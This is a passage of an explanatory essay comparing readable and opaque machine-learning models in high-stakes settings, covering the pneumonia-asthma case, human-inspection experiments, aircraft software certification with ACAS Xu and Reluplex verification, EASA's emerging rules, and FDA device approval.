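Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. Among 300 asthma patients in the test data, 15 die. A model that predicts 5% for them matches the data exactly, so the test doesn't reveal that the prediction is wrong for patients sent home. If a doctor corrects it to 20%, the model predicts 60 deaths instead of 15, and its test score gets worse. More data wouldn't reveal the error either, even from another hospital, if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The error would show up only after doctors followed the model and sent asthma patients home, where 60 of the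 next 300 would die.

### What an additive model recovered

Caruana and colleagues returned to the inpatient records with a generalized additive model, using the same training and test patients as the 1997 study. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
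|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Caruana and colleagues estimated that the 1990s network's AUC on the pneumonia records was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, or roughly 0.863. By that estimate, the additive model with pairwise terms recovered about 70% of the difference. It also beat both kinds of tree ensemble. Some of the improvement over logistic regression came from the additive model's curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had drawn by hand, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When they made the additive model use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

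The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term has only two values, and its plot shows that "yes" lowers the predicted risk. An expert can delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't change their average risk score.

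An expert can easily edit the asthma term, but choosing the right value is hard. Deleting the term treats asthma as harmless, which it isn't. If the expert wants to raise the risk instead, they can't estimate by how much from the records, which contain no asthma patients whom doctors sent home. An asthma patient's score also depends on the curve for another input, which counts the patient's other diseases, including asthma. And if an analyst removes asthma from the data and retrains the model, related inputs such as wheezing may pick up part of the false effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations and would change if someone added or removed inputs.

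Their readmission model is much harder to inspect because it has more than 4,000 terms. The researchers show how it scored three patients, with the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than going through every term. Reading the whole model at a minute per plot would take about two working weeks, which is feasible for a certifier but not for a hospital doctor. Sorting the terms by importance, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, shortens the job, but an error that affects only a few patients could rank near the bottom.

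### Could the team have found the error without a readable model?

An analyst can almost certainly find the asthma problem in the neural network without examining its weights. The analyst changes asthma from "no" to "yes" in each of the 4,352 test records, adds one to the count of diseases so the records stay consistent, and runs the network again. If the predicted risk falls on average, the network has the problem. The same test works for the other 45 inputs.

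Combinations of inputs are harder to test. Pregnancy, for example, isn't among the 46 inputs in the inpatient records, so a network could have learned about it only indirectly, perhaps from sex and age together. A neural network can use any of the 1,035 pairs of inputs and 15,180 sets of three. The additive model uses only ten pairs and no larger combinations, so its 56 plots show everything it can do. Someone testing a network has no such complete set to check and has to decide when to stop.

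The team could also have started from medical knowledge. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model trained only on inpatients has to assume that people who rarely die in hospital would be no worse off at home. Two years later, Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption and explained that the obvious test, sending pneumonia patients home at random, would be unethical because some of them would be seriously ill. The researchers understood the weakness in general terms, but that didn't tell them which patients it would hurt. They might have found out without any model by asking doctors which pneumonia patients they routinely send to intensive care. The doctors would presumably have named patients with asthma.

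Better data would have helped as well. The records behind the 2005 study include people whom doctors treated at home, and admission to intensive care with respiratory failure counts as a bad outcome even if the patient survived. A model trained on that outcome is less likely to rate patients as low risk when they survived because of intensive treatment, though the definition still leaves out patients whom doctors put in intensive care as a precaution.

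Another option is to inspect one model and use another, as a team could have done with New York's manhole records. The Pittsburgh researchers rejected this because the network was more accurate than the rules and might therefore have learned harmful patterns that the rules lacked. Their objection makes sense when the readable model is clearly less accurate. It is weaker when an additive model matches the network's accuracy, but then there is little reason to use the network.

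### Do readers notice only what they already suspect?

The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would have been much harder to spot. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, and someone reading that many will probably question only the strange ones.

The plots of the additive model offer a partial check, because Caruana and colleagues went through many of them and wrote down what they thought:

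| Part of the model | What the plot shows | How the researchers explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lowers risk | Intensive care; delete or redraw |
| Chronic lung disease | Lowers risk | Perhaps earlier or more aggressive care; investigate |
| History of chest pain | Lowers risk | Perhaps the same |
| Heart rate | No change between 40 and 120 | The data contain no heart rates in this range |
| Age 67 | Small jump in risk | Perhaps retirement and a change of insurance |
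| Age 86 | Another jump | Perhaps doctors treat the very old differently, or an artefact |
| Age over 100 | Risk falls | Probably an accident of having few patients |

The 1990s team had readable models of the same records but had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain. Caruana and colleagues found them when they already knew about the asthma problem and could look for other conditions that might bring a patient extra care. This suggests that readers mainly find what they have been primed to find, but also that one discovery can lead to others.

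Heart rate is a better example of a surprise. The plot looked odd, so the researchers went back to the data and found that 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. The database used zero both for a normal value and for a missing one. They describe this as surprising, but a note under a table in the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-authored, had already explained it, so the plot revealed something that people had forgotten or overlooked.

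The jumps in the age curve are more troubling, because a reader who can explain almost any curve will accept some false ones. Retirement at 65 is a reasonable explanation for a jump at 67, but someone could also have thought of a reason for a jump at 62 or 71. Caruana and colleagues admit that they don't know which of these details are real.

A more systematic reader would check every term, even those that look fine, against outside evidence. The audit of the kidney rules did this using the medical literature, though this approach misses errors that the literature shares.

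### Experiments on whether people catch mistakes

All of this evidence comes from experts who chose what to look at and reported what they found. Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In the most thorough of them, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 members of the public online to estimate the prices of flats in Manhattan with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some people saw how the model worked, for instance that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

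People who saw the simple two-factor formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at using its predictions. On ordinary flats, they deviated from the model's price as much as people who had the eight-factor black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting that price.

The researchers also showed participants a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model mistakenly priced $700,000 above an otherwise identical flat with one bathroom. People who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than those who didn't. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and about 0.35 in a repeat with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula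 also made larger errors, and people with no model did best.

Two further experiments suggest a reason. When 1,000 participants had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model, the formula no longer made a difference. In the last experiment, with 800 people, half saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the formula again made people worse at correcting the price, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, the researchers found no significant difference. They think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. If so, the harm is easy to undo, and the warning doesn't require a readable model, since a separate program can flag unusual cases.

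Doctors might take more care over a diagnosis than people paid a dollar or two to estimate flat prices. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Physician's Weekly, they first diagnosed two patients without help and then six with predictions from an AI model. Three of the six predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not.

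Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided performance when they used the normal model with its explanations. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, even though the explanations made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density, which is unrelated to breathing difficulty, in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw this still followed the wrong advice.

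These were post-hoc explanations of an opaque model, so the result doesn't directly apply to a points table or an additive model. It is still a poor sign for any rule that relies on users to catch errors, because the clinicians missed the problem even though they had medical training and an explanation that pointed to the wrong part of the body.

Other medical studies mostly measure whether explanations improve overall accuracy, rather than how often inspection works. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rates only eight of the studies it covers, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The difference between the last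 two figures was not statistically significant. A study of remote diagnosis, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will improve their accuracy, but the same persuasion would do harm when the advice is wrong.

In all of these experiments, people dealt with one case after another while a model gave them advice. A certifier instead has weeks to study a single model, no patient waiting, and a duty to look for problems. The flat-price study includes an example of this kind of work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed a test flat that the model would price badly, so they read the model's coefficients, saw that it put far too much value on extra bathrooms, and designed a flat with extra bathrooms. They write that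 finding such a case would have been harder with a black box.

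## Aircraft software: collision avoidance and Europe's rules for machine learning

Aircraft certifiers spend weeks on a single system, and did so long before anyone proposed putting machine learning in a cockpit. They rely on DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators accept as the way to show that airborne software is fit for use. The standard was designed for programs that people write line by line.

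*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how engineers begin by listing the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and rating each failure by its effect. The rating sets the maximum allowed probability of that failure per flight hour. But nobody can calculate the probability that a program contains a mistake, so for software the rating sets an assurance level instead. Higher levels require the developer to produce more evidence.

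| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Parts of the code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in every decision, each shown to affect the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No minimum |
| E | None | No minimum |

Luettig and colleagues built a neural network that recognises which lamp is connected to an aircraft's computer. Safety doesn't suffer if it recognises none of the cabin lamps, because the emergency lights still work, but recognising none of the emergency lights is hazardous. After considering all the possible failures, they put cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A, though the detection method is the same.

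DO-178C also requires engineers to be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that the software requirements derive from requirements for the whole system. Engineers break the software requirements down until each is specific enough to program, and they write tests from the requirements rather than from the code.

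The last column of the table, structural coverage, is a check on all this. Engineers run the tests and record which parts of the code ran. If a part never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. The third possibility worries certifiers most, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended.

### Full coverage from a single test

A very small neural network is enough to defeat this check. Suppose a drone's controller receives the turn the drone needs, $x$, in degrees, where positive means right and negative means left. The requirement is that the commanded turn, $y$, equals $x$. A network with two internal nodes can do this:

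$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

If $x$ is 3, the nodes produce 3 and 0, and the command is 3. If $x$ is −3, they produce 0 and 3, and the command is −3. Now suppose training went wrong and the second node's output has a weight of +1 instead of −1:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

This network turns the drone right whenever it should turn left.

The same short loop runs either network. For each node, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. A single test with $x = 3$ runs every line and takes both branches of the check for a negative total, because one node's total is 3 and the other's is −3. The faulty network passes this test, and the coverage tool reports 100%, which would satisfy level A.

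In a conventional program, the left turn would have its own line of code. The tool would report that the line never ran, and an engineer would add a test. In the network, the left turn depends on a weight, and every run uses every weight, so the tool would not reveal the missing test. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, make the same point about real networks in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

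Any sensible engineer would test a left turn anyway, since the requirement mentions both directions, but nothing warns the engineer if that test is forgotten. This matters more in a network with thousands of weights, where nobody can list all the behaviours that need a test. Engineers also can no longer trace each part of the software to a requirement. The second node above exists to handle left turns, but in a large network a single weight rarely has a separate function. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a 2025 presentation to the American regulator by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's standards, contrasts this with conventional design, "done by humans for humans".

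### ACAS Xu: half a billion scores in a table

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS Xu is a newer system of this kind for drones. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

Its designers treat the choice as a problem of minimising cost. A collision costs a great deal and a turn costs a little, so the system shouldn't order turns all the time. For each situation $s$ and advisory $a$, a computer works out a score:

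$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $C$ is the immediate cost, $P$ is the chance that the situation a moment later will be $s'$, and the last term is the cost of acting as well as possible from then on. The computer starts with the final moments before a possible collision and works backwards. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Because sensors give only estimates, it also has to allow for several possible situations.

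As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a turn. If the risk of collision is 3% without a turn and 0.1% with one, the scores are 0.03 for not turning and 0.011 for turning, so the drone turns. If the risk without a turn is only 0.5%, not turning scores 0.005 and turning still scores 0.011, so the drone stays on course.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes. At four bytes per score, that is over 500 million scores, which would take a person about 16 years to read at one per second. So the table isn't an inspectable model either. But an engineer can read the costs and probabilities it was computed from, and a computer can go through every entry because there are finitely many.

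The table's size was a problem because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. Each has 300 internal nodes and about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together fit into less than 3 megabytes. Early results showed no loss of safety, and the networks sometimes did better than the table because their scores vary smoothly where the table jumps from one entry to the next.

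The published standard for ACAS Xu, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2020 as DO-386, uses tables. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied were an early prototype. Research on replacing the tables has continued, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites studies of a hybrid version that uses less memory and of an exact implementation under the draft aviation standard for machine learning. Keeping the tables takes more memory but does not reduce accuracy. Higher memory use is much easier to accept than lower accuracy, and it matters less as certified computers improve.

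### What Reluplex proved about the networks

Before the networks were introduced, engineers had tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts infinitely many inputs and could go wrong between any two that were tested. Reluplex, a program Katz and colleagues wrote, can check a whole range of inputs at once.

It does so by searching for a violation. For the small drone controller, it would look for an $x$ between −10 and 0 that makes $y$ positive. In the correct network, every such $x$ sets the first node to 0 and the second to $-x$, so $y = x$, which can't be positive. This proves that no violation exists anywhere in the range. In the faulty network, $y = -x$, and the search immediately finds a violation, for example at $x = -1$.

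Once it is clear which nodes are at zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which the simplex method, a standard procedure from the 1940s, can solve. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids trying them all by letting a node temporarily break its own rule and then repairing it. It considers a node's two cases separately only if it has to repair that node five times. After it had done this for about 10% of the nodes, the others often had only one possible state left.

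Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
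| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation and a weak left turn in progress, the advisory is to continue it or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| The advisory is consistent in a given region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved |

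That makes 130 proofs in 171 attempts, and the recorded running times add up to about ten days.

For the weak left turn, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The second property failed in 35 networks because they are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may keep turning even though the other aircraft is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. They may well be right, but a certifier would want to know why a requirement changed after 35 networks had failed it. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, a computer can find a strange pattern, but someone who knows the field has to decide whether it is a mistake.

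The ten properties also cover only selected situations, and the proofs don't rule out any behavior outside them. Each property concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories and depends on how both aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advisories prevents collisions, and left that for later work. Simulations are still needed because they test the whole series, though only for a sample of encounters.

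Another problem is that Reluplex rounds its numbers, as nearly all software does, so the researchers say they can't guarantee its answers. The aircraft's computer also rounds, perhaps differently, so a proof about the network may not hold exactly when the network runs in flight.

### How far verification had come by 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition in which researchers compare their verification programs. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The organisers chose the limit to keep the total under six hours, but one this short would make little sense if programs still needed days to check a single property.

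The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network, but verification is less advanced than that size suggests. The competition includes only 18 checks on that network, and in the easiest of them a single pixel changes. For other tasks, the researchers who supplied them shrank the networks first. The two vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind chatbots, have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

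Some designers train networks to be easier to verify, and the competition includes tasks based on six of these networks. When their designers gave the leading verification program up to 1,000 seconds per task, it left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided, including 14% of those for one network. The training also reduces accuracy, and for images the reduction is large. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks are right more than 95% of the time. One network trained for verification was right 83.5% of the time, and provably right under all tiny changes in brightness 66.0% of the time. For changes four times as large, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

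Verifying a network also requires someone to write down the property to be proved, and faster verification programs won't remove that requirement. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels. For networks that process images, researchers therefore usually prove that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. Such a proof is useful but guarantees little about other pictures. Meaningful inputs made interpretable models competitive on tabular data, and they also make opaque models easier to verify.

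Proofs about a whole series of decisions are still limited to very small networks. Two of the 2026 benchmarks combine a controller with a model of the machine it controls, as a proof of collision avoidance would need to do. Their networks have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters.

Verification programs can also be wrong. The organisers include tasks with known answers, and award 10 points for a correct result but deduct 150 for an error. The second-place program, vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its success suggests that such tools will become easy to build, but a certifier would need some reason to trust them. One solution is for the program to also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues were considering this in 2017.

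### A simple monitor that can take over

If nobody can prove enough about a network, the designer can limit the damage it can do. In runtime assurance, the network flies the aircraft while a simple conventional program monitors the flight. When the aircraft approaches a state from which a simple backup controller could no longer recover, the program switches control to the backup.

Suppose two drones can approach each other at up to 100 metres per second, the backup needs 15 seconds to turn out of the way, and the monitor checks once per second. The sensors may overstate the distance by 200 metres. The monitor must act when the distance falls to

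$$100 \times (15 + 1) + 200 = 1{,}800 \text{ metres}$$

If these figures are right, the backup has enough time to act whatever the network did before. The certifier can read the monitor, trace it to a requirement and test it under DO-178C without understanding the network. The design has a small inspectable part and an opaque network that can be as large as the hardware allows.

The monitor causes unnecessary takeovers, because many drones that come within 1,800 metres of each other would have passed safely, and the network might have predicted this. A monitor that takes account of heading and speed would interrupt less often, but it would be harder to read. If designers keep refining it, it becomes as complex as ACAS Xu. The loss of capability therefore depends on how simple the monitor has to be.

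Some tasks have no simple monitor. When a network finds the runway in a camera image, no short rule can check the result using the image alone. The designer can compare the result with satellite navigation, but if satellite navigation is good enough to catch every error, the aircraft may not need the camera. Luettig and colleagues used a second neural network to recognise unfamiliar lamps. That can work well, but the monitor is then opaque too, and somebody has to verify it.

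*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes safety nets as a way to certify neural networks, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods European regulators are exploring. But they report that requirements for a learned component are not relaxed merely because it is part of a larger system. A designer who wants a lower assurance level for the network would presumably have to show that the monitor independently catches the network's failures.

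### Europe's process for learned components

Aviation Today (2021) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as aiming to open the black box "as much as practicable". According to *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a presentation by Brat of NASA, the agency accepted from the beginning that this might not be enough, in which case the designer has to reduce the remaining risk by other means. EASA's approach therefore rules out a strict inspection requirement.

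The main text is a 283-page concept paper. EASA published its second issue in March 2024. It isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual design. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

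The paper sorts systems by who makes the decision. At level 1 the AI assists a person, and at level 2 it works with a person who oversees it. A proposed third issue adds level 3, advanced automation, and also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA (2026) opened it for comment until August 2026. These levels are separate from the letters A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could do. A system that only advises a pilot could still get a letter for severe harm if bad advice were dangerous enough.

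EASA wants what it calls learning assurance in place of the trail from requirement to code. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, collects data that represent them, trains the model, and tests it on independent data. The developer then transfers the model to the aircraft's hardware, shows that the transfer hasn't degraded it, and tests it again against the original requirements. Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, from requirements down to code and back up through the tests, and adding a second V for learning turns the diagram into a W.

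Two of the demands are particularly hard to meet. One is evidence that the data and tests cover all the operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small boxes and checking each one. With ten intervals for each input, five inputs, as one might use for an ACAS Xu network, produce 100,000 boxes, and ten inputs produce 10 billion. For a camera, a developer would divide up conditions such as distance, light and weather instead of pixels, and would miss any condition nobody thought to list.

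The other is a numerical limit on how often the model will be wrong on new data. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent, representative tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. For large airliners, the usual limit is one major failure in 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Showing by testing alone that a network meets the first limit without other safeguards would take about 300,000 hours without an error, which a thousand aircraft flying around the clock could collect in under two weeks. The second limit would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340 years with the same aircraft.

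This helps to explain EASA's limits on machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B. At lower levels, it will accept only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change in flight. A wrong turn instruction from ACAS Xu could cause a collision, so a safety assessment would probably put the function at level A or B, where EASA would not at first accept the networks, however many properties Reluplex proved.

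### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA's guidance has separate explainability aims for two groups. One group is engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to understand the model well enough to find faults and justify its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list ways to help them, such as a more interpretable type of model, heatmaps showing which parts of an image mattered, and readable rules extracted from a network. If full insight isn't achievable, the developer has to add other safety measures. An inspectable model would meet this group's needs most easily, but the guidance doesn't require one.

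Pilots and air traffic controllers, by contrast, need information that helps them use a particular output, in suitable detail and at the right time. This is a reasons requirement, and meeting it may not give engineers what they need. A pilot with ten seconds to act might want to see "traffic from the left, 2 kilometres, closing". That describes the traffic and is a good reason to turn right, but the network may have responded to something else. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know what the network responded to.

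The explanations given to the crew may add little safety. The clinicians who saw explanations of a biased diagnostic model still followed its bad advice, even though they had more than ten seconds to consider it. EASA doesn't rely on explanations alone. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

Some evidence suggests that these demands already influence what companies build. According to the 2024 concept paper, most applications still use machine learning, but aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules. EASA gives no numbers, so the shift could be small. Still, anyone who wants regulation to keep inspectable designs in use would hope for this effect, and it happened without an inspection requirement for learned models.

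### The unfinished rules

EASA is turning the concept paper into regulation. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA says respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that it classifies systems by how much authority they have and also by their safety impact.

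These specifications are generic, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to connect them to existing aviation law. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircrew licences to ground handling. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent publications included the first proposal but not the second, which suggests that the second hadn't appeared by then. The wider consolidation phase runs until 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

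The technical detail will come largely from ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard by EUROCAE and SAE International. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that regulators are likely to recognise it as a means of compliance, so developers who follow it would meet the future rules. The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting material, including worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning, should follow by the end of June 2027.

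The first edition of the standard sets the same limit as EASA. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and only up to level C. If the safety assessment assigns a component a higher level, the developer can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, is approving individual applications first and leaving general rules for later. Its first notable case is a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, so here too the network's advantage is efficiency. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D. The company described the network, the training data, the operating conditions and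 the test results, and the FAA agreed to a method for showing compliance. The FAA treated the network no more leniently than it would have treated conventional software.

The FAA also thinks ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the trained model, and an opaque model can pass all of them. They cover how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its errors are likely to be, how confident anyone can be in its outputs, how much a small change of input matters, how the model behaves outside its intended conditions, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

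### Inspection at the top, evidence below

For learned components at levels C and D, aviation regulators require evidence, and in Europe the crew must also be given reasons. The FAA comes closest to requiring more in its 2024 roadmap, where it expects applicants to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions. Because oversight alone is enough, an opaque model could still qualify.

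At Levels A and B, by contrast, the developer has only DO-178C, under which engineers have to review the code and trace every part of it to a requirement. For most software this works as an inspection requirement, though the standard doesn't use the term. If a conventional program can't perform a function, such as reliably recognising an obstacle in a camera image, the capability penalty is the loss of the whole function, and the crew has to perform it or the aircraft goes without.

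The exclusion covers any component learned from data, even one that people can read, such as a seven-line scorecard. But the scorecard's developers could check it against what they know about flying, adopt it as a requirement and have a programmer write it as ordinary code. The certifier would then have seven lines with a reason for each. The ACAS Xu tables reached the standard by a similar route. An optimisation program produced them, and they became a fixed specification that manufacturers can implement. Nobody can turn 13,000 weights into requirements by reading and checking them, so readability is useful at the highest levels even though no rule on machine learning requires it.

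Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit the limit as assurance techniques improve. The ED-324 committee already plans a second edition that covers more kinds of machine learning.

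## Medical software in the United States: device approval and the exemption for reviewable advice

Aviation regulators don't yet accept learned components where a failure could be catastrophic, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed neural networks to detect disease without a doctor's involvement since 2018. The maker has to show that the software works but doesn't have to make it interpretable. American law also exempts some software from FDA review, but only if a clinician can check its advice.

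### What the maker of a device has to show

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A review therefore starts with the software's intended use, meaning who will use it, on which patients, and for what.

Most AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to a device already legally on sale. New types of device with moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices authorised that quarter, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

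The FDA authorized LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, through De Novo in April 2018. The software checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. According to the FDA's public summary, it may be used only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and only with photographs from one model of camera. A clinic's ordinary staff take the photographs. The software then advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to look at the images.

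The evidence came from 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The maker compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images. Of the 819 patients whose results could be compared, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly found no more than mild disease in 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The labelling warns against using it on some groups, such as pregnant women and people who have had laser treatment on the retina.

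Because this was the first device of its type, the FDA also wrote rules for later ones. Makers must document the algorithm, test it on patients, train users, and have a protocol for judging which technical changes could affect safety. They can meet these requirements even if nobody can explain how the network reaches its results.

Makers can now also get some changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make and describes how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that fit it don't need a new submission. Twelve of the 86 authorisations in the second quarter referred to such plans.

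None of these requirements calls for an inspectable model, and the FDA has no general rule that does. In September 2026 the agency cleared DeepHealth's chest x-ray detector (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), which uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it from AI-related terms in public summaries. Inspectable models lose the most accuracy on images, so a rule requiring them would probably remove a large share of the listed devices from the market.

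### How advice escapes device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, takes some clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
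3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but its maker has to comply with the device rules. A company can therefore decline to meet the fourth criterion, which requires reasons, if it is willing to go through the FDA. This criterion gives companies the opposite incentive to device review, where good test results can make up for an unreadable model. Under the exemption, a good explanation can spare the maker from showing the FDA any test results.

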